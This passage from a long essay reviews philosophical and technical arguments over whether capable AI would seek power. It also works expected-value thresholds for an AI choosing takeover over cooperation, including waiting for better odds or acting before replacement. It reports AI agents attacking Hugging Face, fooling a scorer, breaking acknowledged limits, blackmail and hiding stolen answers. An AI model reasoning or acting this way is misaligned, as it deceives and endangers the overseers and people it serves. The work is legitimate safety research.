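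Thorstad's third objection is that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about how the agent will behave. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped those numbers, he would prefer to rob her. If blackmail and murder were also options, he would prefer a crime under most shuffles. But this does not make Thorstad likely to commit one, because his values did not come from a random shuffle. An AI's values will likewise depend on its training.

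This objection is the strongest one against using the theorem as a prediction, because Turner and colleagues do not model how a system acquires its values. They acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Suppose training has a 95% chance of producing a system that accepts shutdown and a 5% chance of leaving it with random rewards. With 999 alternatives to shutdown, the probability that the system will avoid shutdown is about 5%, compared with 99.9% if its rewards were certain to be random. The theorem helps us predict what a system will do if training fails, but not how likely training is to fail.

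### If desires really were random

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has random desires, and asks which acts those desires would make rational. He finds that Sia would be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires or give her more choices later, but finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

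These biases can be slight. Suppose Sia must choose one of three options: a certain outcome, or either of two coin tosses that each decide between two other outcomes. We draw how much she likes each of the five outcomes independently from the same bell curve. She prefers the certain outcome about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. A coin toss usually mixes something she likes more with something she likes less, so it is less likely to be the best of the three.

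The bias towards having more choices can be much larger. In the fork example, it makes the agent go right three quarters of the time, because going right lets it choose freely among three final states with no drawback. In real decisions, however, an act that creates more choices often makes the future less predictable, so the biases can conflict. Gallow has said he has no idea which would be stronger in a particular decision.

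In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute one of Bostrom's examples by arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds a bias towards preserving desires, but he thinks the three biases he identifies together give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

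Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He also assumes that we know nothing about an agent's final goals except that it cares about something. The agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it chooses whatever gives it the best result on average. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or bring them about with a wider range of probabilities.

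An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose one position over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and something more. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if someone had destroyed it. If the better position also lets the agent improve its chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would even run a small risk to get there. More money or computing power might put an agent in such a position.

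Real choices are rarely so simple, because the agent usually gives up some abilities to gain others. Suppose a travel agency picks your holiday at random from four destinations, but offers you a choice of two privileges. You can rule out one destination, leaving the other three equally likely, or you can raise the chance of one destination to a half, leaving the others with a sixth each. The table gives your chance of getting a holiday you would enjoy if you make the best use of each privilege.

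| Your tastes | Strike out one destination | Raise one to a half |
|---|---|---|
| You like every destination but one | 100% | 83% |
| You like only one destination | 33% | 50% |

An easily pleased traveller should choose the first privilege and a fussy one the second, so which privilege gives more useful power depends on what the traveller wants. Tarsney proves more generally that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we cannot use any complete ranking of situations by power to work out which one the agent is more likely to choose.

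But the difficulty largely disappears if the agent could get absolute power, meaning that it could be certain of bringing about any outcome it liked. Both travellers would be happy to choose the destination themselves. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is most useful for predicting how agents will behave when they have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Most agents of the kind he considers would find such power tempting, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to try. If future AI systems have many rivals, as powerful people do now, he thinks the thesis may be of little use for predicting what they will do.

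Even absolute power need not come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, as an AI and its operators might. Tarsney also points out that an agent could dislike seeking power. He does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

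### Training and the pursuit of goals

Some defenders of the thesis do not need to assume that goals are random. Clark's argument about interruption applies to any settled goal that a system needs time to achieve, as long as the goal does not depend on the welfare of the people who could interrupt it.

Others argue that training will favour systems that seek power. Turner describes a future in which agents learn to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions with other AIs, because doing so helped them in training. The video-game system that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone may have been a small example of this. MIRI similarly argues that systems have to be persistent to complete long projects. The argument from training is a serious reply to Thorstad's third objection. Unlike the upbringing that made Thorstad less likely to rob old ladies, an AI's training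 might make it more likely to seek power.

A simple invented example shows how strongly training could favour persistence. Suppose an AI keeps looking for a way round any obstacle in 10% of its attempts at difficult tasks, and gives up when it meets one in the other 90%. Persistent attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 30%. If each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, the odds of persistence double every round. The share of persistent attempts rises from 10% to 18% after one round and to more than 99% after ten. Real training is more complicated.

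However, training can strengthen obedience in the same way. If developers include many tasks that reward the model only if it stops when told to, models that stop will also become more common. A model could learn both to work around a broken file and to stop when its operator says so. The danger is that it will treat its operator's instructions as another obstacle, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

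Clark also cites a 2023 formal argument by Krakovna and Kramar. They consider all the goals that would have led a system to behave well in training, and argue that a system with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Choosing from these goals is more realistic than choosing from every possible goal, but the argument is still about which goals a system might have, and they did not test it by experiment. Developers could rule out some of the dangerous goals by adding situations to training in which the system has to accept shutdown.

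Like score-seeking, persistence in a single task is far from a desire to rule. The argument from training would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit only if training also produced goals that a system could always advance with more power, and too little concern for people to restrain the system.

### What is left of the three claims

Goal Realization needs only small qualifications. Money, computing power and continued operation would help with a great many goals, and Tarsney proves versions of this claim under fairly weak assumptions about what an agent wants. Gallow notes some exceptions, since having more options can make a decision harder and can cause resentment among those who have fewer. He also warns that the claim becomes trivial if "power" just means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*,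 argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. These are reasons to state the claim carefully, but ordinary cases such as money are hard to deny.

Goal Pursuit still holds as a tendency that other things can outweigh. The attack on Hugging Face showed that systems sometimes seek generally useful things, such as login credentials, without being told to. But the theory does not specify how often they will do this, or how much they would give up to get these things. Clark concedes that an incentive of unknown size does not amount to a prediction.

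Neither the theorem nor the argument from misalignment establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for a wide range of intelligent agents. It is still plausible that a system would have a strong reason to take over if it had a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, could always use more power to advance its goals, and cared little about what happened to people. Thorstad has not shown that such a system is impossible or even unlikely. He claims only that the leading arguments for his third claim fail.

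The case for worrying about AI takeover also doesn't need the third claim in full. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some misaligned systems seek power, and a single model could be enough if companies ran millions of copies of it. Tarsney thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry. But if only some systems would seek to dominate, we can't tell from a system's intelligence alone whether it is one of them. We would have to know what goals its training gave it and how much it cared about people.

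## The objection that a drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence

Humans are the cleverest animals on Earth, and many of them want to be in charge. Several scientists and philosophers attribute this drive to evolution rather than intelligence, so they reject the inference that an even cleverer machine would share it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker complains, in a passage that Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes, that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and says the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the same objection in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). The argument has three premises:

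1. People compete for dominance because natural selection favoured ancestors who did.
2. Intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals but does not supply them.
3. Natural selection did not produce AI systems. People design them and choose which ones to keep.

The conclusion is that intelligence alone gives an AI no drive to dominate.

Zador and LeCun support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. If intelligence caused the wish to dominate, we would expect the females to have that wish too.

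The objection is a good argument against inferring ambition from intelligence. Even Bostrom could accept it, since it fits his orthogonality thesis. But Zador and LeCun go further and predict that even in the worst case, robots "will remain under our command". This would follow only if evolution were the only possible source of power-seeking, and a trait that evolved in animals can arise in machines by other means, as flight did in aeroplanes.

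### Waiting for input

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026) that a superintelligent AI would just "sit there waiting for some input from us". He thinks the attack on Hugging Face illustrates this, because the AI finished its task and "dutifully reported its results" instead of using its freedom to pursue its own goals.

Kaplan wrote the day after the story became widely known, and later evidence supports only part of his account. The agents that Wijk and colleagues studied stayed focused on their test, but they were hardly dutiful, since they spent days trying to fool its scorer. An agent that already has its instructions also does not need to wait for input.

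In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the word "goal" misleads people. In his view, the goals of evolved creatures are drives that they carry into every situation and that are tied to a sense of self, while those of computer systems are narrow, depend on the context and involve no wish to survive. He accuses people who fear AI domination of assuming that AI will have goals like those of evolved creatures.

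The distinction is useful, but a system's goals could fall between the two. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed no survival instinct, yet they pursued a goal for days and passed their notes to new agents.

Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, agrees that people wrongly attribute human emotions to machines. But he points out that a life form can survive without consciously wanting to, and that an AI which changed its own code to compete for resources might develop a tendency to preserve itself. If he is right, the third premise may not stay true.

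### Breeding AI like dogs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, some must survive and reproduce better than others, and their offspring must inherit the traits that gave them the advantage. AI models can meet these conditions without DNA because they differ, companies keep the successful ones, and later models inherit some of their features.

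Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expects competition between companies and countries to produce selfish AI. Time's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* gives the example of algorithms that recommend videos and posts. Platforms kept the ones that hooked users and dropped the rest, so the most addictive survived.

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders selected many kinds of dog for obedience and gentleness, and often killed the aggressive ones or stopped them from breeding, which produced the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on a narrower kind of natural selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

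Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, variants arise through small random changes and inherit their traits only from their parents. But AI developers make large, deliberate changes, borrow ideas from rivals and, most importantly, decide which systems to copy. GPT-5, for example, did not emerge from competition among slightly different copies of GPT-4. Boudry and Friederich call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction, and *feral* if it escapes that control.

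Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. An army could select AI systems for killing, just as people have bred dogs to fight. Breeders can also produce something dangerous by accident, as when potato growers who knew nothing about genes produced some poisonous varieties. Developers understand little of what happens inside their models, so they could make similar mistakes. Boudry and Friederich accept this, but argue that selection is not blind just because the selector doesn't understand the mechanism, since a breeder who has never heard of genes can still reject a dog that bites.

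A breeder can select against biting only if they find out about it. An AI that understood how developers choose between models could hide any trait they would reject. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already have to be somewhat selfish to want to hide its traits, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to build up selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, and developers would have to keep failing to select against it.

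That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't address the possibility that training produces a bad goal in some other way and the system then hides it. Boudry and Friederich say they have not ruled out non-Darwinian catastrophes of this kind. In a popular summary, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry says that Friederich is much more worried about AI than he is.

They use aviation to show that commercial competition doesn't have to favour dangerous products. Passengers care about safety, and the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that helped to bankrupt the airline. But plane crashes are widely reported, whereas a customer may never learn that an AI cheated to finish a job. Customers can also reward a product for a harmful trait, as happened with the recommendation algorithms.

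### When selection favours selfish traits

Which traits spread depends on who does the selecting, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 1% of the AI programs copying themselves across the internet resist deletion. Each week, administrators delete half of the ordinary programs but only a quarter of the resistant ones, and every survivor then makes one copy of itself. The number of ordinary programs stays the same, while the number of resistant ones grows by half each week. Resistant programs make up 57% of the total after 12 weeks and 97% after 20.

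None of these programs has to want to survive. The psychologist Peter Marshall makes a similar point about rabbits, according to Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* Selection has probably made running from foxes more common among rabbits, but it has not given any individual rabbit an instruction to stay alive.

Now suppose that developers control all the copying. Resistant models get more work done, perhaps because they are more persistent, so developers who could not tell them from ordinary models would make 20% more copies of them. However, a safety test catches a fraction c of the resistant models, and the developers discard those. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary models by 1.2 × (1 − c).

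If the test catches more than one in six, resistance becomes rarer. If it catches only one in ten, the multiplier is 1.08 and resistance slowly spreads, even though people chose every model. So domestication works only if developers catch a bad trait often enough to cancel any advantage it brings.

| Condition that helps selfish traits spread | Does it hold for today's models? |
|---|---|
| Systems differ and pass on their traits | Yes, though developers make many of the changes deliberately |
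| A selfish trait helps a system to get copied | Possibly, if it improves results and developers miss it |
| Nobody reliably removes systems with the trait | Partly, since developers try to remove it but their tests are imperfect |
| Systems copy themselves without human control | Only in experiments, as far as the published evidence goes |
| The process continues for many generations | There is no evidence of this outside human control |

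Even where all five conditions hold, selection would favour whichever traits spread best, and these might not include a drive for power. Hendrycks himself notes that pursuing individual power to an extreme can make an AI less likely to survive and spread.

### The exchange over "evolvable AI"

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They distinguish "breeder" settings, where people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" settings, where systems reproduce and compete without that control.

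They think even breeding could go wrong. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, part of the network where Szathmáry works, explains that developers will probably select AI for greater cognitive capacity, which may weaken their control. Farmers did not face this problem with cattle because they bred them for milk and meat, not intelligence. In the example above, more intelligent models might learn to pass the safety test, which would reduce c.

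The paper's abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, lists developments that could lead to open-ended evolution, such as agents that deploy themselves and programs that search for better prompts by evolutionary methods. The work on prompts matters because selection requires differences, and exact copies of a model have none. Software can easily give each copy different instructions, even if the model stays the same.

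Boudry replied in the same journal that AI is still domesticated and that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry exaggerate how close it is to dangerous Darwinian evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a model fails once in 100,000 runs, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the failure, but ten million runs after release would produce about 100 failures on average.

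Boudry correctly points out that dog breeders, too, could judge dogs only by their behaviour. But misjudging a model can do more harm than misjudging one dog, because a company may run millions of copies of the model.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case without an explicit prompt and in another by exploiting security flaws. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability could let AI move into an ecosystem setting.

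Selection can favour acquiring resources in software as well as in animals. Rainey (2023) reports that *digital organisms*, simple programs that copy themselves and mutate, benefit from innovations that give them better access to scarce resources. These programs are far simpler than today's AI, but they are a closer comparison to evolving software than computer viruses are. A commenter on Boudry's blog finds it reassuring that viruses have been spreading since the 1980s without taking over the internet. But Boudry and Friederich themselves note that most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so viruses are weak evidence about what evolving software would do.

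Boudry and his critics agree on a good deal. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and accepts that enough generations of competition in the wild could produce systems with drives of their own. The evidence so far favours him, because his critics cannot point to any AI population that has evolved this way. But self-copying agents could do serious damage without evolving, as computer worms already have. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable thresholds for evolvability, and to examine the whole system around a model as well as the model.

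### Motives that need no evolved drive

An AI that stayed domesticated could still seek power as a means to something else. As Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry objects that this reasoning depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. Thorstad and Gallow have shown that some versions of it claim too much. But the reasoning does not depend on an evolved drive, so pointing out that AI did not evolve does not answer it.

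Boudry's argument about deception has a similar gap. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds, which helps its genes spread. Boudry says a language model has nothing comparable at stake, so it only appears to deceive. But deception can also serve a task. The model in METR's report that disguised a stolen answer did so to get credit for the task, whether or not it cared about its own future.

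Human writing is another possible source of motives. Although a language model never had to compete for a mate, it learns from text written by people whose ancestors did. Their novels, biographies and office emails are full of rivalry, and to predict such text well, a model has to learn how ambitious people talk and plan. Natural selection could therefore affect an AI's behaviour indirectly. The News International's *AI chatbot would kill to survive* reports a related view from Helen Toner of Georgetown University, that AI systems can learn about self-preservation, sabotage and deception without explicit instruction.

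Anthropic concluded that its models' blackmail came mainly from pre-training, which gives this idea some support, though the blackmail study did not test for a wish to dominate. Boudry accepts that AI could imitate deceptive people and finds this worrying, but denies that the AI would be pursuing selfish goals.

The same training text describes people who despise tyrants and people who are happy to leave politics to others. A model that picks up human ambition should pick up human scruples too, and its later training and its situation will affect which it acts on. This makes a constant drive for dominance less likely, but occasional lapses could still happen. If a model had 100 million conversations a day and behaved like a power-hungry character in one in a million, it would do so 100 times a day. Most of these episodes would end with the conversation, but an agent with a lasting memory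 and access to other computers might keep pursuing power afterward.

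## When takeover would serve a system's goals better than cooperation

Suppose a small country wants its neighbour's oilfield. Its army is too weak to win a war, so it buys the oil instead. If its army then becomes ten times as strong, the country has a reason to invade, even though it wants the oil no more than it did before.

An AI's ability could affect its motives. Greater ability makes a takeover more likely to succeed, which can turn a goal the system already has into a reason to attempt one. Whether it does depends on the goal and on what the system could get peacefully. A demonstration of hacking may reveal nothing about what the system wants.

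### Carlsmith's prerequisites

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith sets out prerequisites for takeover to be a rational choice for an AI. They concern the system's agency, the content of its goals and its incentives.

To meet the first set, the system must be able to plan, and planning must drive its behaviour. A language model might be able to plan a robbery but write its next sentence without planning. The system must also stick to its plan, unlike someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops. Finally, it must consider taking over. If you ask a friend to fetch you a coffee, she won't consider conquering the world to make sure you get it, and would reject the idea if she did. A system could also overlook a plan it would have liked. Carlsmith compares this to a sociopath who would feel no guilt about robbing an elderly neighbour but never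 thinks of it.

A takeover can serve a system's goals only if the system cares about some outcome in the world, and cares for long enough to complete the takeover and use the power. A system whose goal is to get coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

For a system to attempt takeover, its incentives must favour its best takeover plan over its best peaceful one. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Her choice depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants a life on the run with $10 million, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad failure would be. An AI deciding whether to take over would face similar considerations.

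Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet or nearly meet the prerequisites for agency and goals, because people want AI that can carry out long projects. He is less sure about the time horizon, since many useful tasks are short. He finds it much less clear that the incentives would favour takeover, even for a superintelligent system.

### Calculating the threshold

Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth 100p on average. The system therefore does better by attempting a takeover only if p is more than 60%.

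Suppose the system dislikes what it would have to do, such as deceiving or hurting people, and that this lowers the value of an attempt by 20 whether or not it succeeds. The attempt is then worth 100p − 20, so the threshold rises to 80%. (Carlsmith subtracts the 20 only when the takeover succeeds, which would put the threshold at 75%.) If the system has no such aversion but values cooperation at 95, the threshold is 95%.

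More generally, let S be the value of success, F the value of failure, C the value of cooperation and M the cost of the means. Takeover pays if

p > (C + M − F) ÷ (S − F).

The threshold also rises if failure is worse for the system. If the first system valued failure at −100 instead of 0, it would need a chance of success above 80%.

The table shows what four systems would do as their ability, and therefore their chance of success, increased. Failure is worth 0 to all of them.

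| Value of cooperation and cost of the means | Threshold | 50% chance | 70% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, no aversion | 60% | Cooperates | Attempts takeover | Attempts takeover | Attempts takeover |
| 60, aversion costs 20 | 80% | Cooperates | Cooperates | Attempts takeover | Attempts takeover |
| 95, no aversion | 95% | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Attempts takeover |
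| 95, aversion costs 20 | 115% | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The first three systems eventually attempt a takeover, although their goals never change. The last never does, because even a certain victory would be worth only 80 to it and it already has 95. All four cooperate when their chance of success is 50%, so we could not tell from their good behaviour at that level of ability which of them was safe.

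Developers can try to change a system's goals or its capabilities. Carlsmith thinks AI safety researchers have focused too much on perfecting one of these, either by building an AI they could trust with any amount of power or by making themselves safe from an AI with the worst possible motives. Societies usually combine the two approaches, as when we teach children that stealing is wrong but still lock our doors.

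The calculation leaves out the possibility of waiting. Suppose a system with no scruples has a 70% chance of success now and expects a 90% chance next year. If it is sure to be around next year, it should wait. But if there is a 30% chance that its developers will replace it first, waiting gives it only a 63% chance of success (0.7 × 90%), and it should act now. So a system might cooperate because it is content, or only because it expects a better chance later.

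A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay thinks a misaligned AI would place almost no value on the best peaceful outcome, and would cooperate only through plans that looked harmless while shifting the balance of power in its favour. If he is right about the value, a chance of success close to zero would be enough to justify a takeover attempt, and even a weak system might gamble on one unless it feared failure or expected a better chance later.

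### An AI that could hardly fail

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for expecting AI takeover, such as Bostrom's, assume a system that could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such a system has little reason to worry about failure because it is almost certain to succeed. It can also look for a route to power that its scruples don't rule out. For example, a system with a rule against lying might find a way to mislead people that it doesn't classify as lying, and one that refuses to kill might design another system to do the killing. It would then choose takeover even if it only slightly preferred the results to those of cooperation.

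Bostrom imagines an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip. It takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists and to make spares. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure it has made its paperclip. A takeover that couldn't fail would gain it at most 0.1 on our scale of 100. Carlsmith points out that even a 1% chance of the AI being shut down and the paperclip destroyed would make the plan less appealing. On our numbers, the attempt would then be worth 99, compared with 99.9 for leaving things alone.

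Even an easy takeover might produce a world the system doesn't want. You might gladly accept a flourishing kingdom as a gift, but not want to seize it if you could only do so by destroying it with nuclear weapons. If the ruined kingdom were worth 50 to you and your present life 60, you would not attack even if you were certain to succeed. A system that needed help from AIs with other goals might also have to share what it gained, which would make takeover less valuable to it.

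Once takeover is harder, small changes in motive can matter much more. If the only routes to takeover involved hacking data centres or lying to people, Carlsmith thinks fairly crude training against such behaviour might stop a system from taking them. The attack on Hugging Face makes this less reassuring, since many of the agents broke a limit they had acknowledged. But training could fall short of perfect obedience and still work, if it made the system reluctant enough that its best takeover plan was worse than its best peaceful one.

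Nobody knows whether any AI will be able to take over so easily. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent system would be able to if progress were extremely fast. But many slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and some would be improving computer security or watching for attacks. He is more optimistic about preventing one AI from dominating everybody than about preventing a group of AIs from doing so, because the AIs that people relied on for defence might join the attack.

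### Trade and law instead of conquest

An ambitious AI could also try to get rich. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Carlsmith's 2024 essay, suggests that an AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. War would waste resources and might end with the AI being shut down. Other AIs with different goals would also have reason to resist an AI that tried to take over, so a war might have humans and AIs on both sides.

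Barnett accepts that AIs may be far more capable than people. He argues that even an easy takeover may not be worth attempting, because greater ability also brings greater rewards for peaceful work. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one is worth nothing. If the AI's chance of success rises from 50% to 85%, the expected value of an attempt rises from 50 to 85. But if the value of cooperation also rises from 60 to 90, because the AI can now earn more, it still does better by cooperating.

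Barnett adds that almost nobody fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him. This is a good answer to the claim that different goals must lead to conflict. But Barnett lives among people whose abilities are not vastly greater than his own, and laws protect him. When European colonists were much stronger than the people whose land they wanted, they often took it, although they could have traded for it.

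Salib and Goldstein (2026) are less confident that existing law would keep the peace. They argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that it would probably leave humans and AIs in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, though both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can, so that humans and AIs can make many small deals that benefit both.

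Small deals could be more stable than one grand bargain. According to *Beyond Control*, a summary of Salib and Goldstein's argument, a peace that depends on burdensome promises could collapse after a slight shift in the balance of power. Suppose an AI gains 5 from each deal with a human business and could gain 20 by cheating it once, after which nobody would deal with the AI again. The AI gains more by staying honest if it expects more than four further deals. But losing future deals may not deter it if cheating would let it seize everything and leave nobody able to punish it.

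Sharadin argues that disempowering humanity has downsides as well as benefits, and that extreme power often serves a goal no better than moderate power does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) reply in *Misalignment or misuse?* that the downsides should be very small for a far superior AI. They also expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, which extra resources can always advance, whereas a goal such as having fun tonight is easier to satisfy.

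As an AI grows stronger, war can become a better choice for it than trade. For example, people might control resources worth 100 to an AI, while trade would bring it 60. If a war would destroy half the resources, victory would be worth only 50, so the AI should trade. If it became strong enough to win while destroying only a tenth, victory would be worth 90, and trade might be worth less than before because the AI could do most of the work itself. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest when many AIs have similar power and need the law to protect them from one another, and much weaker when one system, or a united group, could overpower everyone else.

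Takeover could also become more attractive to an AI that expects people to shut it down. If the system that values cooperation at 60 thinks there is a 50% chance that people will shut it down even if it cooperates, cooperation is worth 30 to it and the threshold for attempting takeover falls to 30%. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people attack first and the AI fights, with great harm to both, unless the AI is strictly better off cooperating. The model assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. In practice, people might misjudge a system's incentives and attack it when it would have cooperated, or trust it when it was waiting for a chance to take over.

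Trade does not prevent every kind of takeover, since AIs could gain control lawfully. Another commenter on the essay imagines AIs lobbying to make heat pollution legal and then covering the ocean floor with factories until the oceans boil. Barnett replies that he is mainly concerned with violent or unlawful takeover and concedes that his argument does not cover people voluntarily handing over control.

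### A score-seeker that does not want to rule

A system with open-ended goals could always find a use for more power, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have wanted little more than a pass for themselves or their group. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that even a goal like this could eventually lead to takeover. It covers related motives for doing well in training and tests, such as wanting a high score.

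Redwood considers score-seekers safer than schemers, partly because people are more likely to notice their misbehaviour. Developers can also satisfy them easily, since awarding a high score takes almost no resources. Each copy may care only about its own score, which makes it harder for copies to cooperate with each other.

Developers might change how they award scores, retrain the system or lose control of the company. A sufficiently capable AI that seeks high scores might therefore find it more reliable to take over the scoring process and prevent anyone from interfering than to cooperate. It would seek control to secure its score, not because it enjoyed ruling people or needed their resources.

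For such a system, the chance of success needed to justify a takeover attempt depends on how likely it is to get a high score if it leaves people in charge. If that likelihood is 98%, and a failed takeover would mean no score, it should attempt one only if its chance of success is above 98%. On a nearly impossible task, where it has only a 5% chance of scoring by other means, the threshold falls to 5%. A score-seeker may be easy to satisfy, but that discourages takeover only if its developers do satisfy it, and many of the tasks in ExploitGym were impossible.

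Redwood suggests giving such systems most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate. It admits that the approach is speculative, could make the systems less useful and would not work indefinitely.

A minor offence could also make cooperation less attractive. A score-seeker might start a rogue deployment just to explore its surroundings without supervision. It would then have to keep people from finding out or accept the consequences. If the prospect of discovery reduced the value of cooperation from 98 to 40, takeover could become the better option even if it had been worse before.

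Redwood's argument relies on three assumptions about the score-seeker:

1. It can work out how to secure its score, and will consider plans very unlike those it used in training.
2. It cares about its score over a long enough period to complete a takeover.
3. It still puts its score first when it is powerful enough to take over, and nothing else it has learned restrains it.

### How well the assumptions hold up

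The July attack is good evidence that AI agents can plan. Some researchers think that capable AI might still act on competing habits, each triggered by particular situations, instead of consistently pursuing one goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that planning is so useful that we should expect very capable systems to do it, and that habits can also lead to power-seeking if they helped a system succeed in training.

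Their reply suggests that planning is likely, but it doesn't follow that a system will consider taking over the world. None of the published evidence shows that the July agents considered it. A reader who commented on Redwood Research's post about the attack called the path from score-seeking to takeover a coherent threat model, but said the incident didn't establish it. The reader added that score-seeking is itself an explanation inferred from behaviour.

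The assumption about time is harder to defend for today's systems. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) uses the word *episode* for a set of actions that share a reward. If a system receives its score after an afternoon's work and cares about nothing later, it has only that afternoon to take over. If it treats its whole deployment as one episode, it might have years. Developers could reduce the danger by giving score-seekers small tasks with separate rewards, though Redwood expects this to make them worse at working together. There will also be commercial pressure for longer tasks, because customers may want an AI to manage a pension or help a company grow over several years.

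A chain of short-lived copies could take over if each did a small part of the work, but the early copies would have to trust the later ones to reward them. Philosophers discuss a similar problem in which a driver will take a stranded hitchhiker to town only if he is going to pay her on arrival. Once there, a purely selfish hitchhiker has no reason to pay. If the driver can foresee this, she will leave him behind.

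Selfish copies might face the same problem, since each would be tempted to let the others take the risks. Redwood Research doesn't find this very reassuring, because copies that controlled the scoring system could reward their helpers while giving up almost nothing, and even slight concern for the others might be enough to make them do so. The July attack supports this worry, since some agents risked their own runs to help others. Still, those agents were working on the same test over several days, and cooperating under those conditions is much easier than keeping up a conspiracy across years of unrelated jobs.

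The assumption about generalisation is the most doubtful. The system always has some score to pursue in training, but there may be none in ordinary use, and Redwood Research says it is unclear what a score-seeker would do then. It might behave as if it were still in training, or follow other motives it had learned. Redwood is itself unsure whether a system able to take over would still be a score-seeker, because the system's own reflection and competition among its motives could give it longer-term goals. That could make the system more dangerous, but it would then be an ambitious AI rather than a score-seeker.

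Other motives could also restrain a score-seeking system. A pure score-seeker ignores side effects, but Redwood thinks much of the risk comes from systems that are only partly score-seeking and otherwise benign. If such a system has a 98% chance of a high score through cooperation, takeover can add at most 2 percentage points. An aversion to harming people that outweighs that gain would rule out takeover, however capable the system became. The same aversion might not be enough on an impossible task, where cooperation offers little chance of a high score.

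Redwood has therefore shown that a system can have a motive for takeover without being ambitious, but not that the score-seekers of 2026 have such a motive or that more capable ones will acquire it. The argument would apply best to a system that planned freely, cared about its score for years, doubted that people would keep awarding it and had no serious objection to harming them.

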